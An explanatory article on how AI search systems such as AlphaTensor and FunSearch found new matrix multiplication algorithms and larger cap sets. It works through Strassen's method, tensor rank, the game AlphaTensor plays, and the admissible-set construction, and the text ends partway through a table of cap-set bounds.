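# AI program search on long-open problems in mathematics and algorithms

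## Matrix multiplication, cap sets and what counts as reviving a stalled problem

Program search is the automatic search for a program, or another explicit mathematical object, that scores well on a test a computer can run. Mathematicians have used computers this way for decades, and since 2022 they and others have also used AI systems to search for solutions to problems on which people had made little progress for years. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a system from the AI company DeepMind that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves short programs, including some that build large cap sets, a kind of combinatorial pattern.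 In 2025, DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve and applied it to a wider range of problems.

All three systems broke records, but it is harder to tell whether progress on the stalled problems then resumed. The answer matters for alignment theory, the conceptual and mathematical study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because program search can help there only if the field's open problems resemble these in the right respects.

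### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two matrices, you multiply a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and add up the results. For two n by n matrices, this takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in total, which is eight for 2 by 2 matrices and 64 for 4 by 4. People long assumed that no method could use fewer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*, the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that 2 by 2 matrices need eight multiplications, but failed and eventually realized that seven are enough.

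If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has ae + bg and af + bh in the top row and ce + dg and cf + dh in the bottom row. Strassen's method, here in the form given in Bläser's *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2013), forms seven products and then combines them using only addition and subtraction.

| Product | From the first matrix | From the second matrix | Where it goes in the output |
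|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a + d | e + h | plus top left, plus bottom right |
| p2 | c + d | e | plus bottom left, minus bottom right |
| p3 | a | f − h | plus top right, plus bottom right |
| p4 | d | g − e | plus top left, plus bottom left |
| p5 | a + b | h | minus top left, plus top right |
| p6 | c − a | e + f | plus bottom right |
| p7 | b − d | g + h | plus top left |

The top-right entry is easy to check by hand, since p3 + p5 = a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, as required. The top-left entry takes more work because p1 + p4 − p5 + p7 expands into twelve terms, ten of which cancel in pairs to leave ae + bg.

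Most of the computer searches rely on another way to read the table, as a three-way array of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. One direction lists the entries a, b, c, d, another lists e, f, g, h, and the last lists the four output positions. A cell holds a 1 if the product of its two entries occurs in its output position, and a 0 otherwise. For example, the cell for a, f and "top right" holds a 1 because af is part of the top-right entry. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. This array is the matrix multiplication tensor for 2 by 2 matrices.

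A simple tensor is an array built from three lists of numbers, where each cell holds the product of one number from each list. Every row of the table is a simple tensor. For p3, the lists are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), with output positions ordered top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The cell for a, h and "top right" is therefore −1, but the target has 0 there. The same cell is +1 for p5, so the two cancel, just as ah did in the hand calculation. The seven simple tensors add up to the target array in all 64 cells.

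The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of simple tensors that sum to it. Strassen's method shows that the rank for 2 by 2 matrices is at most seven. Winograd, and separately Hopcroft and Kerr, proved that it cannot be lower, as Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*. Finding a faster method means finding a shorter sum that equals a fixed array. A computer can check any proposed sum cell by cell, with 729 cells for 3 by 3 matrices and 4,096 for 4 by 4.

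### From seven products to an exponent

For ordinary numbers the method isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 14 more additions. It is useful because a, b, c and the rest can themselves be matrices. If we divide two 4 by 4 matrices into 2 by 2 blocks and apply the table to the blocks, we need seven block products. Each takes seven ordinary multiplications by the same method, so the total is 49 instead of 64.

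This works only if the formulas never assume that ab = ba, because matrices do not in general obey that rule. Strassen's formulas meet this condition, since an entry of the first matrix always stands to the left of an entry of the second, and the check above never swaps two letters. A trick of Winograd's, which Bläser also describes, does not. To get ae + bg, it computes (a + g)(b + e) = ab + ae + gb + ge and then subtracts ab and ge. This saves multiplications because ab can be reused along a whole row of the output and ge down a whole column. But it leaves ae + gb, which equals ae + bg only when b and g commute. Tricks of this sort can multiply a 2 by 2 matrix by a 2 by 3 matrix with ten multiplications, but the rank is 11 because it counts multiplications only in formulas that also work on blocks.

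Repeating the splitting k times takes 7^k multiplications for matrices of size n = 2^k, which is n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807. The number of additions, 6(7^k − 4^k), grows at the same rate, but the extra additions delay the benefit. For matrices of size 1024, splitting all the way down cuts the multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million but raises the additions from 1.07 to 1.69 billion, so the total falls by only about 8 percent. The advantage grows with size. Pan (2016) dates the intensive study of the subject to this drop in the exponent from 3 to 2.8074.

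The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n at which the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n by n matrices can grow, up to arbitrarily small margins in the exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) defines ω through rank, as the infimum of the numbers τ for which the rank of the n by n matrix multiplication tensor grows no faster than a constant times n^τ. A method that multiplies n by n matrices with r products, for some fixed n, proves that ω is at most log r / log n. This bound is about 2.807 for 2 by 2 matrices with 7 products, and the same for 4 by 4 matrices with 49. Using 48 products for 4 by 4 matrices would give a slightly lower bound. The exponent cannot be below 2, because any method must write down the n² entries of the answer.

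### Cap sets and their growth constant

The other problem is to find the size of the largest cap set for vectors with n entries. Each entry is 0, 1 or 2, and the vectors are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a set of these vectors in which no three distinct ones sum to the zero vector.

In dimension 2, the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of size 4, because their four triples sum to 11, 12, 21 and 22 modulo 3, and none of these is 00. Three digits sum to zero modulo 3 only if they are all equal or all different. Digits chosen from 0 and 1 cannot all be different, so three such vectors that sum to zero must agree in every position, which makes them the same vector. This holds in any dimension n, so the vectors of 0s and 1s always form a cap set of size 2^n.

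Larger cap sets exist, and the product construction extends them from one dimension to all dimensions. If A is a cap set in dimension n and B is a cap set in dimension m, then writing each vector of A in front of each vector of B gives a cap set in dimension n + m, of size |A| times |B|. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) gives the short proof. If three of the long vectors sum to zero, then their front parts sum to zero and so do their back parts. Because A and B are cap sets, the three front parts must be identical, and so must the three back parts.

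If a cap set has size s in dimension n, its k-fold product with itself is a cap set of size s^k in dimension nk. That size equals the nth root of s raised to the power of the new dimension. The size of the largest cap set in dimension d grows roughly like c^d for some number c, the growth constant, so a single cap set of size s in dimension n proves that c is at least the nth root of s. The four vectors above give a lower bound of 2. A cap set of size 20 in dimension 4, known since 1970, gives 2.1147, while multiplying the four-vector set by itself gives only 16 vectors in that dimension. The largest cap set in dimension 6 has 112 vectors and gives 2.1955. One finite list of vectors can therefore give a lower bound on growth across all large dimensions, and *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that a computer can always decide whether a given list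 is a cap set.

### Where the two problems stood in 2022

Work on matrix multiplication had split into two fields by then. One concerns ω itself. Its record in 2021 was 2.3728596, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. Coppersmith and Winograd had reached 2.3755 some three decades earlier. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains why so little happened in between. Every improvement refined the same technique, the laser method, which starts from a tensor that is cheap to compute and extracts as much matrix multiplication from its powers as it can. Every improvement also used the same family of starting tensors. In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that even a broad generalization of this approach could not get below 2.3078. (The AI company OpenAI has since proved an upper bound of 9/4, and Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication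 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, covers its November 2026 preprint giving 9/4 as the exact value.)

The other field looks for the best methods at small, fixed sizes, and there the record for 3 by 3 matrices was older still. Laderman found a method with 23 products in 1976. The best lower bound is 19, and the true minimum is unknown. Computer searches had found thousands of essentially different methods with 23 products and none with 22. The problem is hard partly because there are so many possibilities to search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* quotes Fawzi as saying that the possible algorithms for 3 by 3 matrices outnumber the atoms in the universe. Computing the rank of a tensor is also NP-hard, so no efficient general procedure is known. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, who were running their own searches in Linz, had not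 tried 4 by 4 matrices because they did not expect anyone to beat Strassen's 49 products.

The lower bound on the growth constant for cap sets had risen twice since the early 1990s, to 2.2101 in 1994 and to 2.2173 in 2004, when Yves Edel improved the construction. Edel took the union of many products whose factors are chosen from three cap sets, A0, A1 and A2, that fit together in a suitable way. A word such as 0121 stands for the product of A0, A1, A2 and A1, and a list of words stands for the union of their products. This union is a cap set if the list is an admissible set, and bigger admissible sets give better bounds. A list is admissible if every pair and every triple of words in it satisfies certain conditions on where their digits differ.

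In September 2022 Tyrrell, then a summer intern at Oxford, raised the bound to 2.2180. It was the first gain in nearly two decades, and it came from the same construction with a better computer search behind it. Edel had used an admissible set of 252 words of length 10, and Tyrrell found one of 330 words of length 11. The search used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a long list of true-or-false conditions hold together, and it finished only after Tyrrell had guessed extra constraints to narrow it down. By Tyrrell's reckoning, a bound of 2.220 by this route would take words of length 17, and there would have to be 12,376 of them. Even if every admissible set one could wish for exists, the construction stops at about 2.233 with the cap sets that Edel and Tyrrell started from. (The bound now stands at 2.2292, according to *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant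 of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026).)

So in both cases, people had gotten nearly all they could from a good construction, and the search for the next improvement had become too large to carry out.

### Language models, evolutionary search and Lean

FunSearch combines a large language model with evolutionary search. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, which also enables it to write computer code. Such models can produce plausible but wrong statements, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues name as an obstacle to their use in science. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates and repeatedly picks some of the best, alters them, scores the results and puts the good ones back. In FunSearch, the language model makes the alterations and a separate scoring program discards whatever does not work.

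Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. Dahmen, Hölzl and Lewis used it in 2019 to verify the best upper bound on the size of cap sets. AI systems now write Lean too. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model wrote each of its arguments in Lean after finding it. Unlike a scoring program, which evaluates one particular object, Lean can confirm a general argument, including a proof that no better object exists.

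### Four signs of revival

Mathematicians have no agreed test for whether a stalled line of work has been revived. A new record is weak evidence, because a number can improve while nothing else changes. Four signs together make a more demanding test.

One sign that a stalled problem has revived is that other people build on the result. Three days after the AlphaTensor paper appeared, Kauers and Moosbauer reported that they had used its method for multiplying 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 in their own search and reduced the number of multiplications from 96 to 95. Follow-up by outsiders is better evidence than a second paper from the same laboratory, since outsiders have less reason to persist with something that leads nowhere.

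If a problem has been revived, new results should also come faster than before, and judging this requires a baseline. For the cap-set lower bound, the baseline is three improvements in 28 years, counting Tyrrell's. For ω, the size of the improvements has to count as well as their number. Records were set in 2012, 2014 and 2021, but the last lowered the exponent by only 0.0000043. A faster pace can also have other causes, such as cheaper computing or a burst of attention, so it is weak evidence that an AI result revived the problem unless later work uses that result.

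A new method or a new understanding counts for more than either. Cap sets are a good example that predates the AI systems. For over 20 years nobody could show that the growth constant is below 3, the trivial upper bound. Then Croot, Lev and Pach developed a new form of the polynomial method, and Ellenberg and Gijswijt used it in 2017 to lower the bound to 2.7552. Program search often produces an object without a new idea behind it. AlphaTensor could not provide the reasoning behind its algorithms, and Kauers said at the time that the real game changer would be a machine that found a qualitatively new algorithmic idea.

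Finally, there should be progress on the question that motivated the work. For matrix multiplication, this was whether ω equals 2, and records at small sizes can fail to bring an answer closer. A 3 by 3 method with 22 products would be the first reduction in the number of products at that size in half a century, but it would imply only that ω is at most 2.814, which is worse than Strassen's bound. Even 19 products, the fewest that the known lower bound allows, would give 2.68, and the record for ω in 2021 was already 2.373. No 3 by 3 method could therefore have improved that record, though small methods may still matter for practical computing. Cap sets are different because any large enough admissible set directly raises the lower bound on the growth constant. A search that finds one finite object can therefore make progress on the original question, even if only a little, though with Edel's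 construction and the usual starting sets it can never raise the bound past 2.233.

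## AlphaTensor: finding multiplication algorithms by playing a game

A shorter sum of simple tensors gives a faster multiplication algorithm, and DeepMind's researchers turned the search for shorter sums into a single-player game. This let them base AlphaTensor on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi through reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error from the results of its own games.

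### The rules

Fawzi and colleagues call the game TensorGame. The board is a three-way array of numbers that starts as the matrix multiplication tensor. On each move, the player writes down three lists of numbers, and the program subtracts the simple tensor they define from the array. Once every cell is zero, the subtracted tensors add up to the original one, so they form a correct multiplication algorithm. The player loses one point per move, so an algorithm with R products scores −R, and the algorithm with the fewest products scores highest.

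Strassen's method is an example of a good game. For 2 by 2 matrices, the array starts with a 1 in eight cells. Strassen's first product, (a + d)(e + h), goes into the top left and bottom right of the output, so the three lists for this move are all (1, 0, 0, 1). The resulting simple tensor also has a 1 in eight cells. Two of them, ae in the top left and dh in the bottom right, match a 1 in the array, so subtracting the tensor sets them to 0. The other six change from 0 to −1. The array now has twelve nonzero cells, four more than before the move.

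If the player continues through Strassen's table in order, the number of nonzero cells goes 12, 12, 10, 8, 4, 0. After five of the seven moves, there are as many nonzero cells as at the start. The schoolbook method clears exactly one cell per move, so it seems to be ahead until the seventh move, when Strassen's method finishes and the schoolbook method has one cell left. The number of nonzero cells is therefore a poor guide to how many moves remain, and a good player needs a better estimate.

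A game ends after 125 moves even if the array is not zero. The player then receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining array. The program computes this bound by cutting the array into ordinary matrices and adding up their ranks. The bound can be loose, as after Strassen's first move, when it is 10 although six more moves are enough. But the penalty still grades failed games by how close they came to zero, so the system can learn from them.

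The game is hard because there are so many possible moves. For ordinary arithmetic, the researchers allowed only the coefficients −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A move for 4 by 4 matrices consists of three lists of 16 entries, so there are 5^48, or about 3.6 × 10^33, possible moves. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) puts this about 30 orders of magnitude above the number of moves available in Go. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only coefficients are 0 and 1, there are still about 280 trillion possible moves.

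### How the system chooses a move

A neural network takes the current array, the last seven moves and the move number as input, and outputs a probability distribution over next moves. There are too many possible moves to list, so AlphaTensor samples 32 from this distribution and considers only those. The network also estimates how many points the player will lose in the rest of the game, which is in effect an estimate of the remaining array's rank. It predicts a distribution of possible scores, and the search uses the average of the top quarter because the game involves no chance and only the best result matters.

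The researchers designed the network for three-way arrays, or tensors. It converts each tensor into three square grids, one for each pair of directions, and repeatedly passes information between them. It ignores the order of rows and columns in the grids because reordering a tensor's slices does not change its rank.

Before each move, AlphaTensor runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It works as follows:

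1. A simulation starts from the current array and follows a path of moves. At each step it favors moves that have a high estimated score, that the network considers likely and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. When the path reaches an array that the search has not yet examined, the network estimates its value and proposes new moves from there.
3. The program uses this estimate to update the statistics of every move along the path. Subtractions can come in any order, so different paths often lead to the same array, and the program merges them.
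4. After 800 simulations (200 early in training), the program picks a move from those that the search visited most.

The finished games become training data. Training shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves the search favored, and its estimates toward the scores the games reached. The improved network makes the next searches better, which produces better games for further training.

### Artificial games, changes of basis and symmetry

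This loop is hard to start because an untrained network almost never reaches zero, and there were few good decompositions to learn from. But examples are easy to make, since adding up randomly chosen simple tensors gives an array with a known decomposition. Fawzi and colleagues generated five million such pairs and trained the network to reproduce the known moves. These artificial games made up 90 percent of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25 percent after that, with the system's own games making up most of the rest. Although random arrays have different properties from the matrix multiplication tensor, training on the mixture worked much better than training on either kind of data alone.

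A change of basis rewrites the same multiplication in terms of combinations of the matrix entries, for example with a + b in place of b. This gives a different array with the same rank, and any solution can be converted back mechanically. AlphaTensor played the game in 100,000 randomly generated versions as well as the original, and it needed to succeed in only one. Converting back can also introduce coefficients that the network could not choose directly, such as the −3 or −4 in some of the 4 by 4 algorithms.

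The system uses symmetry in a similar way during the search. Whenever it runs the network, it first reorders the entries and flips some signs at random, then reverses these changes in the output.

The researchers measured what each component contributes by repeating the search for 4 by 4 algorithms over ordinary numbers with one component missing at a time.

| Component removed | Fewest products found |
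|---|---|
| Artificial games | 64 |
| The system's own games | 60 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Reordering and sign flips | 53 |
| Extra training on the best games | 52 |
| Score prediction by quantiles (replaced by categories) | 52 |
| None | 49 |

Without artificial games, the system found nothing better than the schoolbook method, and it needed all of these components to match Strassen's method applied twice. Each variant has only one figure, so the difference between 52 and 53 means little, but the large gaps are informative.

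Training on many sizes at once also helped. One network played all formats up to 5 by 5, with the size drawn at random for each game. Modulo 2, a network trained only on 4 by 4 matrices found no algorithm with fewer than 49 products, while one trained on all sizes found one with 47. The researchers traced this to two smaller problems, multiplying a 3 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 4 one and a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 4 one. A new network that started with solutions to both quickly reached 47, but one that started with a solution to only one did not.

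### Records and new algorithms

There are 20 formats with dimensions from 2 to 5, counting those that differ only in the order of their dimensions as one. Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor matched the best known number of products in 15 of them and lowered it in the other five.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Previous best | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 times 4 by 4 | modulo 2 only | 49 | 47 |
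| 5 by 5 times 5 by 5 | modulo 2 only | 98 | 96 |
| 3 by 4 times 4 by 5 | ordinary | 48 | 47 |
| 4 by 4 times 4 by 5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 |
| 4 by 5 times 5 by 5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 |

The 47-product algorithm attracted the most attention because nobody had improved on Strassen for 4 by 4 matrices in any arithmetic since 1969. Applied repeatedly to blocks, it multiplies large matrices modulo 2 with an exponent of about 2.778, compared with Strassen's 2.807. The other four records do not beat Strassen's exponent. The largest improvement, from 80 products to 76, gives an exponent of about 2.82. A 5 by 5 algorithm would need 91 or fewer products to beat Strassen's exponent. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who shared the record for ω at the time, told Quanta Magazine that the result felt "a little overhyped" and called it another tool.

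Small improvements carry over to larger formats. To multiply a 5 by 8 matrix by an 8 by 10 one, for example, we can split the five rows into three and two, halve the other dimensions, and apply Strassen's table to the blocks. Four of its seven block products then multiply a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 5 one, and the other three involve only two rows. With 48 multiplications for each larger product and 33 for each smaller one, the total is 291, the previous record. Replacing the 48 with AlphaTensor's 47 lowers the total to 287. By combining algorithms like this, the researchers improved the records for more than 70 formats with dimensions up to 12.

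AlphaTensor also found many algorithms that set no record. The only known way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices over ordinary numbers with 49 products had been to apply Strassen's method twice. AlphaTensor produced more than 50,000 algorithms with 49 products, and the researchers proved that at least 14,235 of them are inequivalent, meaning that no symmetry of matrix multiplication turns one into another. They proved this by computing quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged and showing that these differ between the algorithms. For 2 by 2 matrices, by contrast, every seven-product algorithm is equivalent to Strassen's.

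In one case the search led to a general theorem. A skew-symmetric matrix is one in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found short algorithms for multiplying such matrices of sizes 3 to 6 by a vector. The researchers noticed a pattern in them, extended it to a general algorithm for every size n, and proved that algorithm correct. It uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half of the roughly n² that the best earlier method used, and for large n no method can do substantially better.

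### Why the 47 products work only modulo 2

Modulo 2, 1 and −1 are the same because 1 + 1 = 0, and an algorithm's result in each cell of the array can be off by an even number. In Strassen's method, the −1 and +1 that cancel in the cell for a, h and "top right" become 1 and 1, which also cancel modulo 2. But if the modulo 2 version is used as is in ordinary arithmetic, that cell contains 2 instead of 0.

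Repairing the algorithm means restoring the minus signs. Each sign belongs to an entry in one of the lists, and flipping it changes every cell that entry contributes to, so fixing one cell can spoil others. Strassen's method has a consistent choice of signs. In *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019), Heule, Kauers and Seidl found that 3 by 3 algorithms almost always have one too. Researchers therefore often search modulo 2 first, where there are fewer possibilities, and convert the results afterward.

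The conversion fails for AlphaTensor's records. Fawzi and colleagues gave their 47-product and 96-product algorithms to a SAT solver, which proved that no choice of signs makes them correct over ordinary numbers. The proof doesn't rule out other coefficients, such as 3 in place of 1 or 2 in place of 0. In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) applied a stronger test to more than 100,000 algorithms with 47 products that they had found. If one of these came from an algorithm with whole-number coefficients, the remainders of those coefficients on division by 4 would give an algorithm that is correct modulo 4. To look for one, they let each coefficient either stay the same or increase by 2. When the equations are multiplied out, any term with two or more such increases is a multiple of 4 and disappears, leaving linear equations that a computer can check for a solution.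 None of the algorithms they tested had one.

The tests show that a 47-product algorithm with whole-number coefficients would have to differ modulo 2 from every algorithm tested, but they don't prove that 47 products are impossible over ordinary numbers. Algorithms with whole-number coefficients, such as the three that set records for rectangular matrices, also work in modular arithmetic.

### Speed on two chips

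The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to how long a computer takes. In a separate experiment, the researchers added measured running time to AlphaTensor's score so that it would search for algorithms that run fast on a particular chip. The algorithms multiplied matrices of size 8,192 by splitting each into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks. AlphaTensor's algorithm was 8.5 percent faster than the standard routine on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and 10.3 percent faster on Google's TPU v2. Using Strassen's method twice was already 4.3 and 6.6 percent faster on the same chips, so AlphaTensor added roughly four percentage points on each. At size 20,480 on the V100, AlphaTensor's algorithm was 23.9 percent faster than the standard routine, and Strassen's was 21.3 percent faster. The "10-20% faster" in DeepMind's announcement is also relative to the standard routine, and Strassen's method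 alone provides much of that gain.

These algorithms are unrelated to the 47-product record. They have the same theoretical complexity as applying Strassen's method twice and use more additions, but the compiler can merge their operations more efficiently. The advantage is specific to the hardware. When the researchers ran each algorithm on the other chip, the gains over the standard routine fell to 2.8 and 4.4 percent. The timings also exclude cutting the matrices into blocks and assembling the result, which the researchers argue could take almost no time in a custom implementation.

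### What AlphaTensor cannot do

The limitation Fawzi and colleagues emphasize is AlphaTensor's fixed list of coefficients. The list keeps the number of moves finite and the arithmetic exact, but the search cannot find an algorithm that needs a coefficient of one half unless a change of basis happens to convert its coefficients to ones on the list. The list also excludes complex numbers, which AlphaEvolve's later 48-product algorithm for 4 by 4 matrices uses. In one alternative, Andreini and colleagues train a network whose coefficients can be any real numbers. This covers more possibilities but produces approximate solutions that then need rounding to exact ones.

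AlphaTensor also cannot prove that an algorithm doesn't exist. It found no 3 by 3 algorithm with 22 products, which is only weak evidence that there is none. *AWE* (2026) notes that a SAT solver can prove that a given search space contains no solution, though the problem must be small enough.

AlphaTensor required a lot of computing power and was hard to reproduce. Training took a week on 64 TPU cores, while 1,600 separate processes played the games. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) cites the complex architecture and multiple training phases as drawbacks. Sun and Li (2024) set out to reproduce AlphaTensor in *OpenTensor* and found it very difficult, because the method depends on many tricks and DeepMind had not released the source code. DeepMind did publish the algorithms AlphaTensor found, which anyone can check without knowing how the search worked.

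AlphaTensor searches for only one kind of object, a short sum of simple tensors. Many computations can be written this way, including polynomial multiplication, but even a modest change of task meant redesigning parts of the system. To rediscover the Fourier transform in arithmetic modulo 17, the researchers had to split each move into three, give the network extra inputs and change the scoring. A cap set is a list of vectors, not a sum of simple tensors, so searching for cap sets would need a new game, a network suited to it and a new source of artificial examples.

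## FunSearch: evolving short programs that build cap sets

In FunSearch, which DeepMind published the year after AlphaTensor, a person writes a short program that builds the object and another that scores it. A language model then repeatedly rewrites one function in the first program, usually a few lines of Python, so the system searches through pieces of code rather than lists of vectors. It does not need a new game and a new neural network for every problem.

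### A greedy procedure with one replaceable part

For cap sets, the fixed part of the program is a greedy procedure, which adds one vector at a time and never removes one. The replaceable part is the priority function, which gives each vector a number. The procedure computes the priority of all 3^n vectors. It then repeatedly adds the remaining vector with the highest priority and crosses out every vector that would sum to zero with the new one and one already in the set, until no vectors are left. If several vectors tie, it takes the first in numerical order.

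Suppose the dimension is 2 and a vector's priority is its number of nonzero entries. Four vectors have priority 2, four have priority 1, and 00 has priority 0.

| Step | Vector added | Vectors newly crossed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 10 (because 11 + 12 + 10 = 00) |
| 3 | 21 | 01 (with 11) and 00 (with 12) |
| 4 | 22 | 02 (with 12) and 20 (with 21) |

The result has four vectors, the maximum in dimension 2. Any other priority function would also give four, because a fourth vector can always be added to a cap set of three. The choice of function starts to matter in dimension 3. Counting nonzero entries gives eight vectors, as does giving every vector the same priority. The procedure builds a cap set of nine, the maximum, if the function returns 1 when the third entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3, and 0 otherwise.

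Any set the procedure builds is a valid cap set, whatever the priority function, because the procedure excludes every vector that would make the set invalid. A bad function can only produce a small set, run too long or crash. The size of the set also gives each function a graded score, which distinguishes slightly better functions from slightly worse ones.

The procedure is very simple. It fixes all priorities at the start and does not change them as vectors are added to the set. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch, Davis (2024) expected a more sophisticated search with a simpler priority function to do better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried priority functions that take the current set into account in more sophisticated ways, but these did no better.

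### Prompts, scores and separate populations

The first priority function returns 0 for every vector, which in dimension 8 gives a cap set of 256 vectors. To get a new function, FunSearch picks two earlier ones, favoring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first. It names them priority_v0 and priority_v1, then adds the opening line of a function called priority_v2 and leaves its body blank. The numbering suggests a series of improvements, which the language model continues by writing the missing function. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, and the researchers did not train it further. FunSearch takes four continuations from each prompt.

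One-line comments in the template mention cap sets, but the prompt leaves out the greedy procedure and the scores. Davis slightly overstates the problem in objecting that nobody tells the model what it is working on, so even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also think the model uses little context. They describe it as a source of varied, correctly written programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

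A separate process runs each new function inside the greedy procedure, with limits on time and memory (30 seconds and two gigabytes for cap sets). FunSearch discards functions that crash, exceed the limits or give invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores.

FunSearch stores its functions in ten separate populations, called islands. Each island starts from the same trivial function, and each prompt draws on only one island. Every four hours, FunSearch erases the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. FunSearch uses this arrangement because an evolutionary search can get stuck when no small change improves any function in its population. Separate islands can get stuck on different functions, and the resets shift computing time from the worst islands to copies of better functions.

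FunSearch also favors short programs, though length never lowers a program's score. Within an island, it groups functions that have the same scores on all test inputs and picks a group, with odds that rise steeply with the score. It then picks a function from that group for the next prompt, favoring shorter ones.

In the experiments, 15 copies of the model wrote functions while about 150 processes scored them. The results took on the order of a million samples.

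### 512 vectors in dimension 8

FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in every dimension up to 7, according to a 2024 talk by its lead author (Romera-Paredes (2024), in *FunSearch*). In dimension 8 it found one with 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. The older set came from a complicated combination of cap sets in lower dimensions, whereas the greedy procedure has no method for combining smaller sets. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

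The researchers then worked out the set's structure. The first 128 vectors the program added had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. The 128 without zeros are half of all such vectors, and the researchers found a clue to which half in the code, where a vector's priority depended heavily on whether the entries in three pairs of mirrored positions were equal. The set contains exactly those zero-free vectors in which at least two pairs match. With similar but longer rules for the other vectors, the researchers wrote out the whole set as an explicit construction, which resembles the known construction of the 112-vector cap set in dimension 6. Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author who had also helped prove the upper bound of 2.7552, said of such programs, "When I study them, I learn something" (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023, *FunSearch*).

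The record cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 did not improve the lower bound on the growth constant. It gives a bound of only 2.181, less than the 2.1955 that follows from dimension 6. A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 586 vectors to beat Tyrrell's bound of 2.2180 directly. The researchers therefore used FunSearch to look for admissible sets to improve the bound.

### From 237,984 words to a bound of 2.2202

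An admissible set is a list of words in the digits 0, 1 and 2 that satisfies two conditions. First, for any two words, each has a 0 somewhere that the other does not. Second, for any three words, there is a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or where two of them are 0 and the third is not. In the sets that FunSearch builds, all words have the same number of nonzero digits and no two have them in the same positions, which guarantees the first condition. The words 0222, 1022, 1102 and 1110 are an example. For any three of them, taken in the order listed, the second condition holds at the position where the middle word has its 0.

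The cap sets A0, A1 and A2 that the words combine, which Tyrrell took over from Edel, are all in dimension 6. A0 has 12 vectors, while A1 and A2 have 112 each. They fit together in two ways:

- Two vectors from A0 and one from A1 or A2 never sum to zero.
- One vector from each of the three sets never sum to zero.

This is why the union of the words' products is a cap set. Take three distinct vectors from the union. If they come from three different words, then at some position their blocks come either one from each of A0, A1 and A2, or two from A0 and one from another set, and in both cases the blocks cannot sum to zero. If exactly two of the vectors come from the same word, that word has a 0 at some position where the other word does not, so again two blocks come from A0 and one does not. If all three come from the same word, they lie in an ordinary product of cap sets, which is itself a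 cap set.

FunSearch's largest admissible set has 237,984 words of length 24, each with 17 nonzero digits and seven zeros. Applying it directly to A0, A1 and A2 would give a bound of only 2.146, because each zero brings in the small set A0. Edel's construction first replaces A0 with something larger, as follows:

1. Apply the four-word example above to A0, A1 and A2. Each word gives 12 × 112³ vectors, so the union, B, has 4 × 12 × 112³, or about 67 million, in dimension 24.
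2. Put B in place of A0, and replace A1 and A2 with their fourfold products with themselves, which have 112⁴, or about 157 million, vectors each. Tyrrell proves that the new trio fits together in the same two ways. (This uses a slightly stronger condition that the four words also satisfy.)
3. Apply the 237,984 words to the new trio. Each word contributes seven factors of B and 17 factors of size 112⁴.

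The result is a cap set in dimension 24 × 24 = 576 with 237,984 × 48⁷ × 112⁸⁹ vectors. The growth constant is therefore at least the 576th root of that number, which is 2.2202.

The bound rose in several steps, with Tyrrell's set in the first row for comparison.

| Word length | Nonzero digits | Words found | Most possible | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (Tyrrell) | 7 | 330 | 330 | 2.2180 |
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
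| 15 | 10 | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
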